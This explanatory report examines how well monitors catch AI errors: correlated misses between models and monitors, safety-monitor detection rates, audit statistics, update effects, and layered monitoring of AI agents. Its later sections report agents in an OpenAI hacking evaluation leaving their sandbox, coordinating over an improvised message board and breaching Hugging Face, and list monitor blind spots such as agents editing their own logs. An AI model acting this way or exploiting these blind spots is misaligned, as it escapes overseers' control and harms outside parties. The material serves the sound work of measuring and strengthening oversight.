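Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two models will fail on the same questions more often than chance predicts because some questions are harder than others. Chance-adjusted measures don't remove this effect because they calculate chance agreement as if every question were equally hard. A hard question may also have one especially tempting wrong option, which makes the models more likely to give the same wrong answer.

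A faulty answer key is more misleading, because when both models give the right answer, they are scored as making the same error. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a faulty key. Two strong models both fail on 50 other questions and choose among the three wrong options at random, so they agree on about 17. If they also give the right answer to all 30 questions with a faulty key, they are scored as having 80 joint errors, with the same answer on 47 of them, or 58%. Two weaker models that both fail on 300 other questions, also guessing at random, would give the same answer on at most 39% of their joint errors. Agreement would seem to rise with accuracy even though none of the models' real mistakes were related.

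This could account for part of the trend with capability, but neither study's main figures show how much. It can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more than other models of similar accuracy, because every pair faced the same questions and the same answer key. It also doesn't help explain the results for Google's and Writer's models.

Whether the objection matters to someone choosing a monitor depends on whether the questions are hard or the answer key is faulty. If a question is hard for both models, the monitor misses a real error and the customer gets a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, that a joint failure matters to the user whatever its cause. If the key is faulty, the primary model made no error for the monitor to catch.

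### Three forecasters and 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) reported a very high correlation between different models' forecasting errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

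The models might have known some of the outcomes from their training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were right and extremely confident. The average was then 0.78. He concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

The correlation of 0.77 between the two models' errors doesn't establish that they share a bias. Both errors are calculated from the same outcome, which pushes them in the same direction whatever the models predicted. If two forecasters ignored the questions and independently picked every probability at random between 0 and 100%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 when half of the answers turned out to be "yes". Calculating the correlation separately for questions that ended in "yes" and in "no" would remove this effect.

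The same caution applies to one of Kim and colleagues' tests, in which 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs suited a job. Each model's error was its rating minus a human's, so any two models' errors on the same CV included the same human rating.

In Spiro's data, a better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging the three forecasts would still give a result about 11 points too high.

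### Seven safety monitors

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and often add a monitor that flags such requests. The primary model errs when it answers a harmful request. A flag adds nothing if the model would have refused anyway, so the detection rate that matters is the monitor's rate on harmful requests that the primary model answers.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) measured this rate with Gemma-4-31B-IT as the primary model. The test contained 647 harmful requests in several wordings with the same intent. Karne asked for eight responses each time and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

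Four of the monitors were language models that read the request. Two were probes, small classifiers that work from the primary model's internal numbers. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares those numbers with their averages for harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. The table covers the wordings for which the primary model was most compliant. With these wordings, it answered 340 requests and refused 307.

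| Monitor | Examines | Detection rate, refused requests | Detection rate, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Internal numbers | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Internal numbers | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Internal numbers | 66% | 24% |

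Every monitor did worse on the requests the model answered, which were the ones where it was needed. The attention probe missed 55% of all 647 requests. If its misses had been unrelated to the model's behaviour, it would have missed about 186 of the 340 answered requests, but it missed about 265. Its AUROC of 0.92 did not reflect this gap. The gap was small for gpt-oss-safeguard in this part of the test but larger with other wordings.

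Karne tested whether the model was right to answer some requests because they were milder than the ones it refused. The test used the 344 requests that the model had refused in one wording and answered in another. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344, both rated at least one answer harmful.

Using two monitors helped very little, because 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair, counting a flag from either monitor, missed 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. The best single monitor missed 116 when its threshold was lowered to give the same false-alarm rate. All seven monitors together, with a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, missed 184, more than the best one alone.

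Karne thinks the primary model and the monitors missed the same errors because they all relied on how openly the harm was worded. To test this inside Qwen3Guard, he altered its internal numbers as more open wording normally would, but left the text unchanged. The share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random alteration of the same size had no effect, while one derived entirely from harmless text raised the share to 96%. This is strong evidence that the monitor responded to the wording itself, though it comes from one monitor and one kind of alteration.

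Retraining reduced the problem. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in varied wordings, and its detection rate on 105 answered requests that it hadn't seen rose from 0.24 to 0.98. But it now also flagged 16% of harmless requests in one style of wording. Giving it harmless examples with the same variety cut these false alarms to about 1% and left the detection rate at 0.89. However, false alarms on harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

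All the requests were single messages in English. Language models wrote and judged most of the test material, and people checked a sample. The main results also held for a second primary model, Qwen3-32B.

### Where shared blind spots come from

| Cause | How both models come to fail | Example with head scans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Neither has learned from enough cases of a rare kind | The training scans include hardly any thin bleeds |
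| Shared labels | Both learn the same wrong answer | Radiologists recorded thin bleeds as "no bleeding" |
| Shared inputs | The information is missing or damaged for both | The patient moved and blurred the scan |
| Similar architecture | Both lose the same detail | Both shrink the image, and a thin bleed disappears |
| Similar objective | Training rewards both for the same shortcut | Both rely on the swelling that usually comes with a large bleed |
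| Difficulty of the case | The evidence is close to the limit of what anyone can tell | The bleed looks like ordinary tissue |

These causes usually occur together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture, but such models often descend from the same trained model and so also share data and objectives. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but says his study can't separate them. The five Stanford networks learned from the same scans, but the errors they shared with the detector were mostly on faint bleeds or lookalikes, so the difficulty of the cases explains the result as well as shared data does.

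Of the causes of shared errors, difficulty has the best separate evidence, which comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The students used no training data or labels and chose their own algorithms, yet they made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. Their education may have given them some of the same misconceptions, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made.

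Karne's study is the clearest case of a shared objective that rewards a shortcut. Openly harmful wording is a good sign of a harmful request, so a model that learns to refuse and a monitor that learns to flag both benefit from relying on it, and both miss harmful requests that lack it. The retraining shows how easily a new shortcut forms. If only the harmful examples have a certain style, the monitor learns to rely on that style.

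Errors in shared labels are a particular problem because they also distort the test. If a thin bleed is labelled "no bleeding" in the archive, and both the detector and the monitor repeat the mistake, the hospital will count a joint miss as a correct answer that didn't need flagging. The same label can also produce a false joint miss if neither model has learned the mistake and both recognise the bleed.

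When the input is missing information, adding models that use the same input can't restore it. The likely-error monitor for runways failed on noisy pictures for this reason. A monitor with a different source of information, such as the patient's symptoms or a second scan, might catch the error.

A human reviewer avoids some but not all of these causes. A radiologist who re-reads a scan doesn't share the detector's architecture or objective, but works from the same image of the same difficult case. In the British breast-screening study, the readers and the model both cleared many women whose cancers appeared later.

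## Measuring joint misses and making them rarer

Fang and colleagues could count 138 joint misses at Stanford because they knew the diagnosis for all 2,919 scans. A hospital that wants to count joint misses by its own detector and monitor also needs cases whose true outcomes it knows.

### Testing the monitor on real errors

The hospital first runs the detector on archived scans that have confirmed diagnoses and that neither model was trained on, and keeps the scans the detector gets wrong. It then runs the monitor at its everyday threshold on those scans to measure the detection rate, and on a sample of correctly read scans to measure the false-alarm rate.

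The errors used to measure the monitor's detection rate must not come from its own flags, because the rate would then be 100% by definition. Errors that doctors noticed are only a little better, since they are probably the most obvious ones.

Researchers often test monitors on whether they detect unusual inputs, not on whether they catch the model's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that many methods said to catch a classifier's wrong answers are tested only on whether they recognise a shift in the data. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), recent studies have found that methods tuned for unusual data generally do worse at finding errors. The six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared also ranked differently on the two tests.

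A single overall detection rate can also be misleading. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had AI agents build simulation models of factories. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models, 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers, and 6 hit a spending limit before producing a model. The team then applied eight automatic checks, including one for parts that vanished on their way through the factory.

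| Kind of error | Errors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Worker counted as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Demand doubled twice | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | 1 |
| Priority rule that nobody had asked for | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift handling that didn't match the instructions | 1 | 0 |

The detection rate was 53%, but the checks caught the mistake about breaks every time (15 out of 15) and other errors almost never. The check that flagged the wrong time unit did so by luck, since it had reacted to something unrelated. If the agents stopped making the mistake about breaks, these checks would give almost no protection. Even the 15 out of 15 probably overstates how well the checks work, because the team wrote them after seeing how the agents failed.

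The nine errors about demand had the same cause. The instructions said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. Agents running on two different Claude models doubled demand again in all nine attempts, so using one to check the other would not have caught the error.

Some kinds of error also do more harm than others. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines the three measures used in the runway study (safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost) so that engineers can give each threat its own safety score. A hospital could use such scores to weight a missed large bleed more heavily than a missed tiny one.

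### No misses so far: the rule of three

A monitor that flags every error in a test may still miss some later. If its true miss rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no misses among n errors is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this *rule of three* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last two columns of the table show how many outputs with known outcomes the hospital would need in order to collect that many errors.

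| Errors tested, none missed | Upper 95% bound on miss rate | Outputs needed if 5% are wrong | Outputs needed if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 | 600,000 |

Supporting the claim that the monitor misses at most 1% of errors requires testing it on 300 errors and having it catch them all. If it misses one, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%.

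The bound for one kind of error is much weaker. If only six of the 300 errors are thin bleeds and the monitor flags all six, it could still miss up to 39% of thin bleeds. (With so few cases the shortcut 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

The rule also requires independent cases, as *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) shows with false alarms. Its check is meant to flag AI agents that extract a value from an electronic component's datasheet without properly reading it. The check raised no flags on 207 sound extractions, which would put the false-alarm rate below 1.4%. But the 207 were repeated runs of three models on the same 25 facts. Counting each pair of model and fact once leaves 74 cases and raises the bound to 4.0%. Counting each fact once leaves 25 cases and raises it to about 11%. A hospital has the same problem if many of its 300 errors come from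 repeat scans of a few patients.

### Why disagreement can't reveal joint misses

Once the system is running, the easiest new evidence to collect is cases where two checks disagree. These might seem enough to estimate the number of joint misses. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, based on how many fish they catch both times in two catches.

Take the two checks from the discussion of thresholds. Each catches 400 of 500 errors, but the second catches only 30 of the 100 that the first one misses, so both flag the same 370. The fish formula gives

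400 × 400 / 370 ≈ 432 errors in total

Staff already know about 430 of the errors, so they would conclude that about two are left, when there are actually 70. The formula is valid only if the two checks err independently. If they don't, staff can't tell from the flags how many errors both checks missed.

Somebody therefore has to review cases that no check flagged. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 public incidents involving AI systems, and in 19 of them (53%) no monitoring alert had fired. People discovered those problems through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. The 53% is not a general failure rate for alerts, because companies seldom publicise problems that an alert stopped early, and nobody can report problems that went unnoticed.

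### Auditing 2,000 unflagged outputs

The invented monitor from the threshold examples raises 2,390 flags on 100,000 outputs, and 400 of those flags are for real errors. The team assumed a detection rate of 80%, or 100 missed errors. To test this, it picks 2,000 of the 97,610 unflagged outputs at random, asks people to check them, and finds six errors:

6 / 2,000 = 0.3% of unflagged outputs are wrong

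0.3% × 97,610 ≈ 293 missed errors

400 / (400 + 293) ≈ 58% detection rate

The estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors. The 95% interval is about 107 to 636 missed errors, which means a detection rate between roughly 39% and 79%. The assumed 80% is just outside that range. If the monitor really missed only 100 errors, the audit would find about two on average, and six or more only about 2% of the time.

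Even an audit that found no errors could not have confirmed the 80% detection rate. By the rule of three, finding zero errors in 2,000 is compatible with about 146 missed errors, which would mean a detection rate of 73%.

A larger audit narrows the interval slowly. If the team checked 8,000 outputs and found 24 errors, the estimate would still be 58%, with an interval of about 48% to 68%. At five minutes per output, four reviewers need about five shifts to check 2,000 outputs and 21 shifts to check 8,000. They could spread the smaller audit over a month at 100 outputs per working day, but the result would be a monthly average and might hide one bad week.

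Teams can save work by sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the threshold, where misses seem more likely, as long as they weight each group's results by the group's size. They still need to sample low-scoring outputs, because all 138 joint misses at Stanford had the least suspicious score possible.

Reviewers checking the sample need a source of truth that doesn't share the models' blind spots. For a head scan, a later scan or the findings from an operation would be better than a second look at the same image. If reviewers have to use the same image, they should at least judge it before seeing the detector's answer.

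Reviewers' own mistakes can change the result a lot. If they recognise only half of the errors in the sample, the six they found imply a total of 12, and the detection rate is about 41%. If they wrongly reject one correct output in 1,000, about two of the six aren't errors, and the rate is about 67%. A second person should confirm each error before anyone calculates the rate.

The reference may also be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also asked AI agents to rebuild a published expert model of a welding workshop that makes parts for offshore wind turbines. Three agents that wrote the model as ordinary code got production times about 6% longer than the expert's. Because all three differed by a similar amount, the team suspected the original and found that one step in it occupied the wrong crane. After they corrected the expert model, nine newly built models agreed with it to within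 0.4%.

### What makes joint misses rarer

The best remedy depends on why the monitor missed the error. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) classified the errors that language models missed when reviewing the work of AI agents. In two of its tests, the monitor had the relevant evidence in view in 69% to 81% of the misses. In the other misses, it had never reached the right file or passage. Extra information could have helped with those, but catching the errors that were in view required a monitor with better judgment.

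**Different inputs or sensors.** Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, gave a simulated car an emergency-braking monitor with its own lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light. The monitor prevented 54% to 76% of the crashes the driving software would have caused. They didn't test a monitor that shared the driving software's sensors, so the study can't show how much of this came from the lidar. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same source tended to be misled together. At equal safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

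Rules and physical measurements don't learn from the primary model's training data, so they can't pick up errors from it, but they cover little. Ye and Lin had an apparatus that could physically measure some of the quantities in the datasheets, but it could check only 2 of 37 facts, and in both cases it only confirmed that a value was in the stated range. In the factory study, the eight automatic checks caught 11 of 45 defects that the team had planted in correct models, while comparison with a separate reference model caught 32. Every defect the eight checks caught was also caught by this comparison or by a basic test of whether the model ran. Although somebody has to build it, a complete second model is a much better check than a few rules.

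**Training the monitor on different data** is the most obvious remedy but has the least direct evidence behind it. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies choose the same wrong answer only slightly less often than models from the same company. For head scans, training the monitor on another hospital's archive should help most if thin bleeds are rare or mislabelled in the first archive, but it won't help with a bleed that is practically invisible in the image.

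**Planted errors.** Staff can insert known errors and repair whatever the monitor misses. This is quick and the right answer is known, but people plant only the errors they can think of. Ye and Lin's check, which looks at whether an agent used its reading and search tools, caught all 50 planted faults. However, in each one the team had removed exactly the tools the check looks for, and the paper describes the result as "by construction".

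Ye and Lin then let the agents use every tool but made the tools return either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agents answered in 8 of 100 runs, and all 8 answers were wrong. The check can't detect such cases because the agents did use their tools. Planted errors can also make a monitor look worse than it is. The eight factory checks caught 24% of the planted defects and 53% of the real errors. Planted errors are useful for finding the kinds of error a monitor can't detect at all, but they give a poor estimate of its detection rate.

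**Training on known misses.** Karne's retrained safety monitor caught far more of the requests it used to miss, but it also raised more false alarms on some harmless ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how companies commonly store large numbers of camera images from running systems, label them later and retrain the model. It suggests keeping the cases that a monitor flagged. That improves the primary model, but the monitor didn't flag the joint misses, so an audit has to find them. At the rate in the invented example, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 unflagged outputs to find 300 misses, and hold back some of those misses for testing.

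### When a weaker monitor is the better choice

A team adding a second monitor should care mostly about the errors the first one misses. Suppose the first monitor catches 400 of 500 errors with a 2% false-alarm rate, and the team can add either a strong monitor that resembles the first or a weaker one that works differently. Either would bring the combined false-alarm rate to 4%.

| Second monitor | Errors it catches alone | Of the 400 the first catches | Of the 100 the first misses | Errors the pair catches |
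|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 420 (84%) | 395 | 25 | 425 (85%) |
| Weak but different | 300 (60%) | 250 | 50 | 450 (90%) |

The weaker monitor does worse by 120 errors when tested alone, but it adds twice as many catches. The 250 errors it shares with the first monitor make no difference to the pair.

The team could instead lower the first monitor's threshold to reach the same 4%. In the earlier example, this caught about 87% of errors, or 435. Adding the similar monitor is therefore worse than lowering the threshold, while adding the different one is better if it catches more than 35 of the 100 errors the first monitor missed. To find out how many each candidate catches, the team has to test both on errors the first monitor missed, which it can take from the audit results.

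The comparison changes if the weaker monitor raises many more false alarms than the strong one. The team would then have to lower the other options' thresholds until every option produced the same number of false alarms.

### Why an update means testing again

A measured detection rate applies only to the version of the primary model on which it was measured. When the model learns to avoid some errors, the remaining errors may be harder for the monitor to catch. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this can happen in practice.

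The driving software was a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulated city, and the researchers saved five versions of it during training. All five ran with the same monitor, an ordinary program without machine learning that tracked obstacles and braked when one was too close. Each version drove 2,400 trips with different routes and amounts of traffic, and each trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.

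The team then replayed the recorded trips with the monitor switched on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent accidents but not cause any. The table compares two of the five versions.

| Traffic | Driving software | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
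| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither used the monitor. The monitor made every version safer, but with it on, version 5 crashed 18% more often than version 2.

If version 5 had only stopped causing crashes that the monitor could prevent, the monitor's detection rate would have fallen but accidents would not have risen. Accidents did rise, so version 5 must also have had more crashes per kilometre that the monitor couldn't prevent.

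If the monitor's detection rate had stayed the same as that measured with version 2, version 5 would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions. It actually had 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the driving software and its monitor together after every change, which is much more work than testing each one separately.

Even at its best, the simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is, as Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge.

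A later paper, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), found another way for an update to weaken a monitor. Duan trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of two open language models for four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or private information. Duan then changed the language models in up to 12 ways while keeping the classifiers the same, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

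After *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular purpose), the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After *quantization* (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory), it fell that far in only 1% to 3%. Drops of this size were most common for the classifiers for private information, at 57% of all their comparisons, and least common for those that predicted refusals, at 8%.

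The information was usually still in the updated model, but in a slightly different form. Duan gave the old and new versions the same unlabelled prompts and used the results to convert the new internal numbers back into the old form. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring the score above 0.70 to count as successful.

A monitor that sees only inputs and final answers avoids this problem but can still have the one Terrosi and colleagues found. A repaired classifier may also have it, since Duan tested how well the classifiers sorted prompts in general, not how many of the updated model's own errors they caught.

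*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how the physical world will respond to an action, similarly warns that a successful update is no evidence that an earlier safety claim still holds.

After the head-scan detector is updated, the hospital has to run the new version on the labelled archive, collect its errors and test the monitor on those. The old collection of errors is out of date because the new version no longer gets some of those scans wrong and makes mistakes that the collection doesn't include. Once the new version is in use, the hospital also has to audit a fresh sample of unflagged outputs. If only the monitor has changed, the hospital can reuse the old collection, because the detector still makes the same errors.

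## Monitoring AI agents as they work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through tools, for instance by reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. It may work for hours without consulting anyone, whereas a head-scan detector gives one answer per scan. An agent's errors are actions, and some of them can't be undone. A check on the finished task could not have prevented an incident that Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

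### Checking a whole run

Each action in a run can look harmless even when the run as a whole is harmful. Suppose an agent's task requires it to read a customer list and, an hour later, to send a file to a supplier. Only a monitor that examines both actions can detect that the file it sent was the customer list.

Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector that the data company built on this principle. The detector puts an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order, splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, and combines the findings into a verdict on the session. If the judging model fails or gives a malformed answer, the detector records a failure rather than counting the session as harmless.

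Judging each action by itself also produces too many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a run of 500 harmless actions has a 39% chance of at least one flag, assuming the flags are independent. Rare errors accumulate in the same way. If one action in 10,000 is unauthorised, about 5% of 500-action runs contain at least one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed some new kinds of failure, and the company paused internal access to the model when they appeared.

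Some problems are hard to see even in a complete run. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitors are likely to miss: slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination between several agents, changes an agent makes to its own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. A monitor has to compare runs to find coordination.

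### "Expected" depends on the instructions

A monitor needs the user's instructions and the limits of the agent's authority as well as the list of its actions. If an agent deletes 2,000 files, the list alone doesn't show whether it is doing what its user asked or destroying a colleague's work.

Arora describes an OpenAI agent that was gathering public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. He argues that a monitor should treat this pattern as a red flag. That seems right for someone else's website, but a coding agent routinely meets obstacles such as missing files and failed installations, and its user usually wants it to find another way. A rule that flagged every workaround would produce so many alerts that the serious cases would be hard to find. The monitor has to distinguish deliberate limits from other obstacles,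 and Arora points out that many organisations never write those limits down.

Snowflake's own results show how much this matters. Staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in a fixed set of internal data.

| Finding after review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

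Most of the false alarms were for legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Reviewers needed the original request, evidence of authorisation and the outcome to tell legitimate work from attacks, and the judging model's confidence was a poor substitute for that information. The figures come from the product's vendor, Snowflake, and cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Snowflake designed the detector mainly to find people misusing agents, although some confirmed cases involved agents that had gone beyond their instructions.

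### Written criteria or a record of normal runs

A reviewer with written criteria checks an agent's whole run against a list of misconduct, such as deception or unauthorised access. It can take the agent's instructions into account, but it may miss misconduct that is not on the list.

The other design compares a run with a record of normal runs and needs no list. A simple version counts how often each type of action followed the previous one in past runs. An action that followed in a share p of cases has a surprise of −log₂(p) bits. One that follows half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that follows once in 1,000 times has about 10 bits. The table applies this to part of an invented run by a coding agent.

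| Action | How often it followed the previous action in past runs | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file | 50% | 1.0 |
| Edits the file | 40% | 1.3 |
| Runs the tests | 80% | 0.3 |
| Contacts a server | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Reads a file | 25% | 2.0 |

The average is 2.9 bits per action. If the company has scores for 999 earlier runs, it can rank the new score among them to see how unusual it is.

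Averaging over a long run can also hide a rare action. If the other 499 actions in a 500-action run average 1.1 bits, the contact with the server raises the average only to about 1.12, and the run looks ordinary. A better score is the highest total over any ten consecutive actions. The company should then compare runs of similar length, because a longer run has more chances to include something rare.

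This detector flags the agent's contact with the server even if the user asked for it, which would be a false alarm. Separate records for each kind of task would help, but a new kind of task has no record. Like any baseline, the record may also include past misconduct or come from an older version of the agent. Misconduct spread over a slow series of ordinary-looking actions is hard for both designs to detect.

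OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a related comparison, in which the company removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool calls. Staff can then compare models without the usual differences in users and tasks. However, an agent may detect inconsistencies in the imitation and behave differently because of them.

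The company also tracks how often its monitors raise flags during training, which checks the monitors' output against historical data. A rise in flags can mean that the model is behaving worse, but it can also result from changes to the tasks or the monitor.

### OpenAI's monitor of March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored coding agents inside the company using GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the remainder came mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

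OpenAI tested the monitor by comparing its flags with reports from employees. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently and added others that they had not reported. But errors that people notice are an easy test, and the comparison can't reveal cases that both the monitor and employees missed. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misconduct in open-ended real work.

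OpenAI's coverage figure also needs checking. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports on tests that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, ran between 21 July and 11 August. The groups found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That is a hundred times the gap OpenAI stated in March, though OpenAI's figure covered an earlier period. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults the groups found.

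Gaps in coverage reduce the detection rate. If a monitor catches 80% of the misconduct in the traffic it reviews, but a tenth of all misconduct is in traffic it never reviews, it catches 72% overall. The unreviewed traffic raises no flags, so on a dashboard it looks like good behaviour.

Anthropic has had a similar problem. According to Diario TI, the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations were in some internal traffic that the company reviewed only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, which gives a single run a 1 in 500 chance of review.

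### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and were not supposed to have internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its misconduct monitors on the internal evaluations where the incident began. The 99.9% figure for coding traffic therefore did not apply to these agents.

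*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes other warnings. An internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board about a month before 27 June, and had also seen agents access the internet without permission. On 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

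By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage on an internal server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, but the breach of Hugging Face still followed.

The alert of 27 June flagged real misconduct, but the people who investigated it let the agents continue. The setting may partly explain their decision, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that would look suspicious elsewhere. This makes it especially important to write down in advance which actions end the test. Leaving the isolated environment, or *sandbox*, is an obvious candidate.

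The early signs could also have undermined a monitor based on normal runs. If staff had built its baseline from June's runs without inspecting them, the baseline could have included the message board.

### The four layers of October 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that safety teams should receive alerts within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*. OpenAI published the fuller design on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). *Misalignment* here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving users or acting without permission. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* and Diario TI.

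| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal numbers | Flagged traffic goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation to test evidence | Serious cases go to layer 3, or straight to staff where there is no layer 3 |
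| 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs, system data and past incidents | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |

The probes are small classifiers that take little compute to run. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms, which suits a quick first check. It also sends a random 5% of runs for further review because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. A run with misconduct that the probes miss therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of further review.

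Because the model reviewer checks that sample, the sample can reveal cases that the probes miss only if the reviewer catches them. Finding the cases both miss requires auditing runs that the reviewer has cleared.

The two most sensitive kinds of traffic, internal use of Codex and reinforcement learning of the most advanced models, skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The reviewer checks both kinds of traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

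At layer 2, a security investigator looks for incidents that may need immediate action, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if nobody is in danger. Separating the two should reduce needless alerts, since a strange remark in a transcript may interest researchers without needing an urgent response. Layer 3 adds a different source of information, so a network log may show a connection to an outside server that an agent left out of its account of its work.

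By late October, the system covered every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the system also covered all internal deployments that use tools.

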